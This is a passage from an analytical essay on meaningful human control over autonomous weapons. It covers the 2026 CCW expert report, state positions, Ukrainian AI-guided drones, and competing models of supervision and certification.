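- *Deactivation.* People can deactivate the weapon in time, or the weapon has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it, or both.
- *Perimeter.* The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against "military objects".

Most of these measures limit the scope of an attack. Purpose matters indirectly, because a human who assesses proportionality has to know what the attack would gain. Operator supervision is optional, since a self-destruct timer would satisfy the measure on deactivation. The munition over the hillside could therefore comply if it destroyed itself after twenty minutes, even though nobody could watch it or call it back.

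Elsewhere, the draft would have states prevent automation bias as far as possible, provide operators with understandable displays, and train personnel in what the weapon can and cannot do. These provisions would improve supervision where it exists, but they would not require it.

The draft would probably not cover the woman who confirms strikes at a console. If the weapon cannot fire until she confirms, a human operator intervenes in the engagement, so the weapon is not autonomous. The general law still applies to her and her superiors. Article 57 requires the people who decide on those strikes to do everything feasible to verify the targets, and accepting the software's list unchanged would be a poor way to verify them. But no measure in the draft specifically addresses software that proposes targets to people.

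The draft also contains no numbers, and the ICRC pointed out in the September debate that measures of this kind set no maximum area or time. A navy could limit a weapon to one ocean for one year and claim to have limited both area and time. The better answer to that claim is the condition that the people responsible must be able to anticipate the weapon's effects, because nobody could foresee what it would meet in an ocean over a year.

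### What changed by September 2026

UNODA (2026) lists a draft final report of 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group formally adopted the report on 4 September. On the last evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run late without formally missing its deadline, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

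The experts changed the central phrase from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel supported the new order because it thought the old one encouraged people to read the phrase as requiring continuous supervision. Britain also preferred the new order, and argued that human control is only one of several kinds of control that may be needed to comply with the law. Others worried about what the change would allow, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, urges delegates to link the word "human" to both nouns. The worry is reasonable, because under the new order an automatic cut-off might count as "control" even if no human exercises it. Greece replied in effect that the surrounding text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

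Other changes removed whole provisions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes several of the late cuts to pressure from states including Russia and the United States.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
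| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | Removed |
| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Removed |
| Restriction to "military objects" | Included | Removed from the July draft |

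The row on applicable law follows the chair's description. Human Rights Watch describes the result more narrowly, as covering only IHL. Under either description, the change makes it harder to argue from the text that human rights law also applies.

One of the deletions was the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. In a United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall" in the paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, but replacing it with "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. He left the subject to possible future negotiations, which Austria and Brazil regretted.

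The July draft had also required the weapon's functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The chair kept these words in the revised draft of 3 September and tried to clarify them, although some delegations objected that they were not agreed terms in the law of war. The report that the group adopted a day later omitted them. The omission matters for control over scope because a commander who sets a boundary relies on the weapon to stay within it. The ICRC had called predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. According to the chair's later summary, however, people must still be able to understand how autonomous weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

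Paragraph 36 of the adopted report contains the measures on control. At the start of the final week, it still covered the chain of command, operational limits, changes to the mission and deactivation, according to the Human Rights Watch statement. Delegates then argued over how binding the measures should be and what they should include. Bangladesh objected to wording such as "can limit" because it feared this would make safeguards optional. Canada did not see the measures as existing or cumulative obligations, while the ICRC wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon, with details varying by case. The chair's proposal that week had dropped the reference to the number of engagements, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The ICRC denied that this reference merely repeated the limit on scale.

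They had good reason to want it back, because a commander can limit a swarm of drones to a small area for ten minutes and still authorise hundreds of strikes. Human Rights Watch did not list the limits on targets, area and duration among the provisions lost late in the process, which suggests that those limits survived in some form.

### Which weapons the report covers

The limits in paragraph 36 apply only to weapons that meet the description in paragraph 25. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes that paragraph as describing "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by its operator.

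The chair put several understandings of this paragraph on record before the group adopted it. According to the United Nations transcript, everything in the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended or on its primary function. The group had considered proposals to include those tests but did not adopt them. So a weapon that could kill people seems to remain covered even when an army sends it to destroy an unoccupied radar.

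The chair also distinguished, on record, a group of targets that people "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation, from a class within which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses within a class remains covered. Roff's two colleagues disagreed about much the same question in the case of the LRASM missile.

Under this distinction, an attack may fall outside the report if people exercise more control over its scope. That is sensible if they have found the formation and know what is around it, but a formation can be large. If an officer identifies an enemy division, with hundreds of vehicles spread over 40 kilometres, and sends weapons to attack whichever vehicles they detect, the officer has chosen the group, but the weapons' selection of targets within it determines nearly everything that happens on the ground. Some of those vehicles may be in villages that nobody has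 checked.

The distinction is also hard to reconcile with the test of capability. A commander could send the same missile against one identified convoy in the morning and against any destroyer in a strait in the afternoon. The missile is autonomous on both occasions if the test is capability, but only in the afternoon if the test is the choice of targets. The chair said that delegates should read the provisions together and consistently, but they could still disagree about a missile that can do both.

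Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! article, has a different concern, about which technology the text covers. Earlier drafts covered only technology that was functionally integrated with a weapon. That excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair thought the new phrase "operating together" meant the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, and argues that the paragraph could now cover parts of a network of sensors and software merely because they are capable of contributing to an attack. States might then have to carry out a legal review of those parts under Article 36 of the Protocol. This would burden armed forces, but it might also bring some target-finding software under scrutiny.

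### The Red Cross's proposals

The ICRC thought the July draft was good enough to start negotiations but too weak for a treaty. In its August 2026 working paper, it proposed two additions.

Restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would limit armed forces less than it may appear. An army could still bomb a warehouse that the enemy uses to store ammunition, as long as people selected that particular warehouse, but it could not send a weapon to look for such warehouses by itself. The restriction would limit an army more in a war against an armed group that fights from ordinary pickup trucks, since lawyers could disagree about whether a truck with a machine gun bolted to it is military by nature or only by use. It would not protect the people around a target, because it would still allow an autonomous weapon to attack a tank parked beside a clinic.

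The other proposal was to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any whose target profile represents people. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans them. The proposal would still allow a weapon that attacks tanks, even though it kills their crews, because its target profile represents the vehicle.

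The ICRC found it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which targeting people this way would not carry a significant risk of violations. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and a soldier can surrender in a second by raising his hands, while a tank's status is far more stable. The ICRC also warned that such weapons, once developed, could spread to law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It added that armed groups or criminals might misuse them.

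This prohibition would in effect require a person in the loop for attacks on people. An army could still use a remotely operated weapon against soldiers, but a human would have to select each soldier or approve each strike. The ICRC therefore favours limiting the scope of attacks on objects and requiring a human decision for attacks on people. Miller's on-the-loop weapon, which attacks any enemy combatant in an area unless an operator objects, would be illegal.

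Neither proposal appears in accounts of the adopted report. Human Rights Watch also wants a prohibition on targeting people, but was willing to leave it for later negotiations.

### How governments read the text

Turkey joined the consensus only after putting its own interpretation on record. It said that the text does not require constant direct human control, and that the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing IHL. It added that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. Turkey reads the word "must" in the text as describing only obligations that each state already has. It did not accept that these formulations reflect settled customary law, and it opposed any binding instrument.

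Israel, Singapore and Canada read the human role in a similarly flexible way. Israel said people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Singapore objected to a proposal that humans should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. It argued that nobody could intervene meaningfully when a weapon is used against missiles that arrive within seconds. This is a strong objection to a universal rule, but it has little force for a munition that spends hours over land. Canada thought the context should determine whether control is direct or indirect and whether people exercise it before or during the attack.

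Bangladesh accepted indirect control in principle but warned that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural". The example of the officer who ticks every box on a form illustrates this danger, and the text contains no test for detecting it.

Russia's position gives states the most freedom. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, records Russia's view that human control over the functioning of these weapons is important for compliance with the law, but that states should decide its forms and methods. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought the weapons could reduce harm. But if each state may choose the form of control, two states can endorse the same sentence while one requires a live operator and the other only a launch order. Austria told the same meeting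 that legal clarity was needed to avoid a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

Britain described a sequence in which the law applies to people, people judge the expected effects of an attack, and armed forces put those judgements into practice through measures that control both the weapon and how they use it. This is close to Article 36's description of control as the mechanism that transmits human judgement into a technology. But Britain cautioned against focusing on responsibility at a single moment, because that could overlook controls at other stages of the weapon's life. It welcomed the report and wanted work to continue within the CCW.

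The United States relies mainly on its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012. As of March 2026, the latest update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive still categorizes weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less by how sophisticated the technology is. Sari notes that the 2023 version defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. This seems to exclude the programmer who chose the training data, one of the people Roff thought the word might cover.

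The directive combines limits on scope with a fallback to supervision. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), weapons must complete engagements within a geographic area and other constraints that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. If a weapon cannot do so, it must break off or obtain further operator input before continuing. A weapon with no radio link can only break off. This rule could work well when the weapon can detect that it has left its limits. It gives no protection when the weapon misidentifies a fuel lorry as a missile launcher, because that error does not trigger the requirement to break off or obtain input.

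US officials have also argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and endanger fewer civilians. That may be true of a particular weapon. It supports careful testing and use, but it is not by itself an argument against binding rules.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse their text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. By early September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, including 70 parties to the CCW, more than half of its membership. JURIST reports that by the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an instrument or were open to negotiating one. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort.

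A majority was not enough under the consensus rule. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. On 21 November the parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, they told the group to use its two extra years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument whose legal form they have yet to decide.

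Switzerland's foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward", while Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, described how little the parties had agreed. Both descriptions are fair. The group's previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, and the new one is to draft the instrument. But Austria had warned in September that more deliberation would not resolve the outstanding issues, and the group's recommendation on legal form will go back to a body where any party can block a treaty.

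## Can control over purpose and scope replace supervision?

The law of war allows some attacks that nobody can watch or call off, provided people have limited them well enough beforehand. It is harder to say whether armed forces should rely on such limits. This question comes up often in the war in Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio links that operators need to supervise their drones.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

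The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on abandoned warehouses near the Russian border, where a Russian drone team seemed to have moved in. The Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, and his navigator, Bober, wanted to kill the team or drive it away. Another pilot had already tried twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jammers had stopped them. Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Bober compared the camera image with a map and agreed that they had found the right building. Lipa then flipped a switch and the software took over. The radio link failed during the dive, but the drone continued and exploded against an outer wall. People could still watch the attack through a second drone, which filmed the explosion, but they could no longer stop it.

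Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, gives ordinary drones a similar ability. The pilot flies to within sight of the target, places a cursor over it and selects "pixel lock". The software then steers the drone to the target, even if it moves. This defeats many jammers, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. A portable jammer protects a radius of only about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot can lock on from outside it, and the drone needs no signal as it flies in. If the link survives, the pilot can still intervene. In an unarmed test of Underdog, the pilot twice took back control just before the drone reached a moving car.

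The first Underdog modules could cover the last 400 metres of an attack by themselves. By summer 2025 the modules could cover 2,000 metres, and by the end of the year NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 of them, though drones under full human control were still far more common. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that the technology then spread to longer-range drones, which began attacking Russian supply convoys heavily in spring 2026. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, cites 130 strikes by such drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, which have a range of over 200 kilometres, in three months. Most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

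CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, reports that this kind of guidance raises the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. DroneXL (2026) gives a hit rate above 70 per cent for Schmidt's drones. Yet technicians told the *New York Times* that these weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both claims can be true. Many ordinary drones fail because a jammer cuts the link or the pilot is inexperienced, and the software helps with both problems even if a skilled pilot with a clear signal would aim better. But the figures measure only how often drones reach their targets, not how often the target was the wrong one or civilians were nearby.

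The pilot's choice of target may also be becoming less important. In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. By the end of that year, the *New York Times* reported that some could identify targets by themselves at the end of a flight. Ukraine's defence ministry says its long-range drones analyse live video to identify military equipment during the final approach (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, expects that AI may be taking the lead in battlefield decisions by 2027 (Kakissis, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026).

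Lipa's Bumblebee probably falls outside the Geneva experts' description of an autonomous weapon, because he and Bober selected the building. It is still a good test of the two readings of meaningful human control, since Lipa and Bober set the purpose and scope of the attack about as narrowly as anyone could and then lost the ability to supervise it.

### When circumstances change after launch

The most obvious objection to relying on control over purpose and scope is that a good decision can become a bad one before the weapon arrives. Suppose a farmer had walked into the warehouse to look for his tools just after the link failed. Lipa might have seen the farmer on the second drone's video but could not have saved him.

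How serious this is depends mostly on how long the weapon is beyond recall and how busy the place is. In an invented example, a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour towards a lorry parked beside a road, and civilian vehicles pass the lorry at random, one every ten minutes on average. The chance that at least one of them arrives within *t* minutes is:

P = 1 − e^(−t/10)

From 400 metres, the drone takes about 14 seconds to reach the lorry, and the chance is 2.4 per cent. From 2,000 metres, it takes 72 seconds, and the chance is 11 per cent. For a munition that circles above the road for six hours, the chance is nearly 100 per cent. A longer lock-on range protects the drone from jammers but leaves more time for something to go wrong.

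An operator supervising the attack could not prevent all of this harm, even with a working link. CSIS reports that signals to these drones can take two to three seconds to arrive, and the operator also has to notice the car and decide what to do. There is little time for that in a 14-second dive, but plenty over six hours if the operator is still paying attention.

Designers could instead make the drone break off whenever it loses its link. This would guarantee that no attack continued without a supervisor, but it would let the enemy stop any attack by jamming the link. A better compromise might be for the commander to decide before each launch whether the drone should continue if the link fails. It could continue towards an isolated gun position but break off near a village. That decision is part of setting the attack's scope, and making it well depends on the commander's knowledge of the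 area.

Tight limits can therefore replace supervision when an attack ends well before its surroundings change. They cannot replace it on a six-hour patrol over a busy road, because any survey done before launch would become out of date.

### When a purpose permits almost anything

A commander could give "weaken the enemy's supply system" as the purpose of a month of drone strikes. That is a real military aim, but almost any vehicle on a road behind the front might contribute to it. Axe's article pictures a Hornet about to hit what the caption calls a Russian van. The van may well have been carrying ammunition, but a purpose this broad would give the operator little reason to check whether it was.

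Recognition software would not necessarily solve this problem either. CSIS describes a Ukrainian module called ZIR that can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, among other things, but recognising a minivan does not reveal whether it is carrying ammunition or food.

A vague purpose also makes civilian harm easier to justify. If the expected gain is "winning the war", almost no number of deaths looks excessive. To prevent this, the law of war requires attackers to weigh civilian harm against a "concrete and direct" military advantage.

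One way to test a stated purpose is to ask the commander to describe an object of the right type, inside the permitted area, that she would leave alone. The commander who wanted to get a rescue helicopter past the enemy's air defences would have spared a radar that could not cover the helicopter's route. A commander who wants to weaken the enemy may be unable to name anything she would spare, and then her purpose does not limit the attack. Another test is to ask what result would end the attack. A commander could lie in answer to either question, but asking them would expose many purposes that exclude nothing.

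Supervision does not remove the problem, because an operator ordered to weaken the supply system can refuse to hit an ambulance but has no basis for deciding which of two lorries matters.

### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders cannot see what a commander intended, so a rule about purpose is hard to enforce. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. Ukraine considers these the first documented civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this and several other attacks and concluded that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*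 (2026). Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the drone carried a small Nvidia computer, which the company does not sell in Russia but which is available on resale markets.

The investigators may well be right about the software, although they work for one side in the war. But wreckage can show at most what a drone could do, not why the people who launched it sent it there or what risk to civilians they accepted.

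The same difficulty affects supervision. If a pilot locks one drone onto a target and software locks an identical drone onto another, the wreckage of the two may look the same. According to CSIS, Ukraine encrypts the software on its drones so that Russia cannot copy it. This encryption would also make outside inspection harder.

Written records would help with both. An army could require commanders to record each attack's purpose, target types, boundary and time limit before launch, and to keep the weapon's log of where it went and what it struck. Investigators could then compare the record with the log. This works best for scope, because they can check whether the weapon stayed within its boundary and time limit. The stated purpose could still be a standard phrase that staff copy from one order to the next. Armies also keep such records secret, so an outsider would see them only if a treaty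 or a court required it.

### The dignity objection

One objection to autonomous weapons applies however accurate they are. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, told diplomats in Geneva in 2016 that letting machines decide when and where to use force against humans would "reduce those humans to objects". Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, find two concerns in this statement: that the weapon represents a human being as a set of data points, and that it removes the chance that a person will show mercy, as soldiers sometimes do when the law does not require it. A designer might program the weapon to recognise a white flag, but it would still lack a person's ability to respond to a situation nobody had foreseen.

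In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a disagreement about dignity between two philosophers. Robert Sparrow argues that people at war must still acknowledge each other as persons, and that when an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody decides whether this particular target should live or die. Susanne Burri replies that a robot following its algorithms is not being disrespectful, just as a lion hunting its prey is not being inconsiderate. Amoroso and Tamburrini think Burri reduces the decision to kill to checking whether the target is legitimate.

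Burri is right that a machine cannot insult anyone, but Sparrow's complaint can be about the people who launched it. Someone who released a lion into a crowd would show contempt for the people in it, even though the lion would not.

Narrowing the attack does not answer this complaint. A weapon that may kill one soldier, within one minute, in one small field still selects that soldier because a sensor reading matched a target profile. The best reply is that ordinary warfare is often no more personal. An artillery officer shells a trench without knowing who is in it and cannot show mercy to a particular soldier there. If such shelling is compatible with the soldiers' dignity, it is hard to see why a tightly limited autonomous attack on the same trench would not be. Someone who accepts Sparrow's argument in full may have to condemn much of existing warfare.

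Ordinary supervision would not satisfy the objection either. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person that Lavender marked hardly acknowledged those people as persons. Someone who did so would have to think about each target and have enough time and freedom to spare them. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would avoid most of the problem, because autonomous weapons could then select only objects. But Boulanin and colleagues note that similar concerns could apply to the people inside a vehicle or building.

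### Four cases compared

| Case | Could someone stop the attack? | Had people set a narrow purpose and scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Underdog's unarmed test | Yes, and the pilot twice took back control | Yes, one car that the pilot had picked |
| The Bumblebee at the warehouse | Not after the link failed | Yes, one building, to remove a drone team |
| Lavender, as Israeli officers described it | Yes, but with about 20 seconds per target | No, thousands of people with high scores |
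| The Zaporizhzhia drone, as Ukraine describes it | Apparently not | Apparently not, since software chose the final target |

The last row is the least certain, because Russia's orders for that drone are unknown.

The attack on the warehouse seems easier to defend than the use of Lavender, even though only the officers using Lavender could have stopped each strike. Boulanin and colleagues would say that the officers' approval counted for little, because they argue that if people merely rubber-stamp a machine's choices, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. But the two cases differ in many other ways, including the number of civilians nearby, so the comparison does not prove that purpose and scope always matter more than supervision.

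A jammer can cut a drone's link to its operator in mid-flight, leaving the drone unsupervised. An army that intends to supervise every strike therefore still needs to set a narrow purpose and scope for each one.

### Strict supervision with agreed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini start from the view that people must always prevent errors that a machine would miss, remain answerable for war crimes, and make the decisions that affect people's lives. No single form of supervision suits every weapon, so they set a strict default and allow exceptions that depend on the weapon's task, its surroundings and how it works.

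By default, a person must select each target or choose it from a list that a program suggests. These are the two strictest of Sharkey's five levels. The model allows less control in certain cases:

- **Approval of a target that a program selects.** This is enough if planners chose the target beforehand and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It may also be enough for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, because the operator can check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering.
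- **A veto.** This may be enough for weapons that only defend against objects, such as incoming shells. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini had suggested it for any weapon with exclusively defensive functions.
- **No human involvement after activation.** This is unacceptable unless the limits on area and time are so severe that the choice of target is still reliably traceable to the operator.

States would have to agree on each exception, and any weapon they had not discussed would stay under the default. The ability to learn, to operate in a swarm or to circle for long periods (the Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours) would count against an exception.

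Amoroso and Tamburrini call limits on area and time without supervision "boxed autonomy", and they use Brimstone, a British missile, to illustrate the problem. In one mode, Brimstone searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn. It cannot circle and wait, so the operator must be confident that the box contains valid targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this mode a borderline case but would not make an exception for it, because the missile, rather than the operator, appears to choose what to hit. They add that an early version with only this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force had the missiles modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

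Under this model, the munition over the hillside would probably be unacceptable because it circled and chose its own target, as Brimstone does in the box. But its commander could argue that he had limited it to one strike in twenty minutes on a small, surveyed hillside, so the choice was still traceable to him. If states accepted that argument, they would accept that control over scope can sometimes replace supervision.

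Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept the Bumblebee attack, since they place munitions that lock onto a target someone has already selected at the strictest level of human control. Sharkey's ideal included the ability to break off an attack quickly, but their version of this level requires only that a human select the target and start the attack. A drone that flies its last two kilometres without a link therefore counts as being under the strictest level of control, even though nobody can prevent an error on the way.

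The default also has a weakness, because an operator can satisfy it by choosing from a program's list of targets, and Sharkey warned that people tend to pick whatever is at the top. Amoroso and Tamburrini respond that designers must make the reasons for the weapon's suggestions understandable and that armed forces must train operators to question them, but there is still little evidence that this works.

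The model would be politically difficult to adopt. A state whose navy depends on automatic guns to stop missiles would be unlikely to sign a treaty with this default unless it already included an exception for those guns. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the prospect of exceptions will win over reluctant states. But a single party to the CCW can block both the treaty and any exception to it, and Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that supporters may have to negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did.

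### Limits that partly make up for one another

The SIPRI and Red Cross report has no default level of supervision. Boulanin and colleagues describe three kinds of control, which they expect armed forces to combine:

- *Limits on the weapon*, such as the types of target, the area, the duration, and a mechanism that deactivates it if it malfunctions.
- *Limits on its surroundings*, such as fences, warnings, or a zone that civilian ships and aircraft may not enter.
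- *Supervision*, with the ability to intervene.

Limits on the surroundings sometimes let a commander keep civilians out of the area, rather than try to predict whether they will be there, as she usually does. The other approaches mostly leave out this option. Armed forces already use it with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and some air-defence systems. Keeping civilians out is much harder in a town, or when the enemy controls the ground.

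When one kind of control is weak, the others have to be stronger. For example, if a ship faces more incoming missiles than its crew can follow, the crew can't supervise the weapon well, so the weapon and its surroundings need stricter limits. Boulanin and colleagues also expect enemies to jam communication links, and conclude that planners then need tighter limits on targets and a reliable way for the weapon to shut itself down.

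Boulanin and colleagues see limits to this substitution. They think that most situations will call for all three kinds of control, and that supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable conditions. They would probably always require supervision or direct human control for weapons that attack people, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. For weapons that attack objects, they can imagine narrow circumstances in which nobody needs to supervise. They also insist that design and planning decisions cannot replace controls at the point of use.

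The hillside munition could meet this standard. A military radar is unlikely to become a civilian object within twenty minutes, the hillside was empty, and the staff had surveyed it that morning. A munition that searched a town for the same radar would not meet it if jamming prevented supervision, because the commander could neither keep civilians away nor foresee where they would be.

This approach fits the evidence better than a single rule for every weapon, but it does not establish how much of one control is needed to make up for losing some of another. Suppose two commanders each lose the link to a munition they had planned to supervise for an hour. One cuts the search to thirty minutes and the other to five. Both can claim to have compensated for the lost supervision. Boulanin and colleagues offer a general test that requires users to have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects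 and to exercise judgement and intent. Although a cautious commander could apply this test well, a reckless one could easily claim to have passed it.

The report also addresses purpose less fully than scope. It calls for people to exercise intent in each attack, but none of its three kinds of control requires anyone to explain what the attack should achieve, so the officer who bombed a bridge because it was on a list could satisfy all three.

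### Certification

Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, would replace real-time control with what she calls meaningful human certification. Her experiment on Tomahawk missiles is part of the evidence for automation bias. She argues in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that someone under fire who has to make sense of too much information in too little time is very far from having meaningful control. She thinks people have the most meaningful control when they decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions.

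She compares two disasters. In 1994 American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a surveillance plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on that plane, who was speaking to the fighter pilots, did not know this. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but planners had used faulty maps and their review missed the error. The fighter pilots had to identify moving aircraft under pressure, while the embassy was a fixed building that planners had plenty of time to check.

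Cummings therefore proposes two layers of certification. First, a senior commander certifies that a target is lawful and serves the mission, and sets the conditions for attacking it. Second, manufacturers and armed forces certify that the weapon can find and hit such a target. She thinks that the Tomahawk already meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets, and does better than a tired pilot under fire. A weapon that attacks moving or unexpected targets would have to be shown to perform significantly better than people in similar circumstances. If it could, she believes that armed forces would be obliged to use it. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

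Cummings's proposal gives people considerable control over the purpose and scope of an attack, and it would already permit an unsupervised strike on a fixed building. It would exclude most weapons that search for their own targets until someone could prove how well they work. In 2019 she judged that no weapon relying on machine learning for its vision came close to meeting that standard, because such systems could fail to recognise a school bus lying on its side. AI has improved greatly since then, so her judgement may no longer hold.

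Her other difficulty, which she admits, is that engineers do not know how to certify such systems. Suppose trained crews misidentify one target in 1,000. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon does better, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive trials without an error, in realistic battle conditions. The enemy would then change its camouflage, and the software would need retraining. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers constantly retrain their recognition software on new data to keep up with decoys and disguises. Each new version would need its own certificate.

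Certifying the weapon also cannot correct a mistake about the target. The bomb that hit the Chinese embassy worked as its makers intended, and the missile that destroyed the school in Minab did too, if officials are right about that strike. In both cases the first layer failed, and Cummings gives much less detail about how to test commanders and their staff than about how to test machines.
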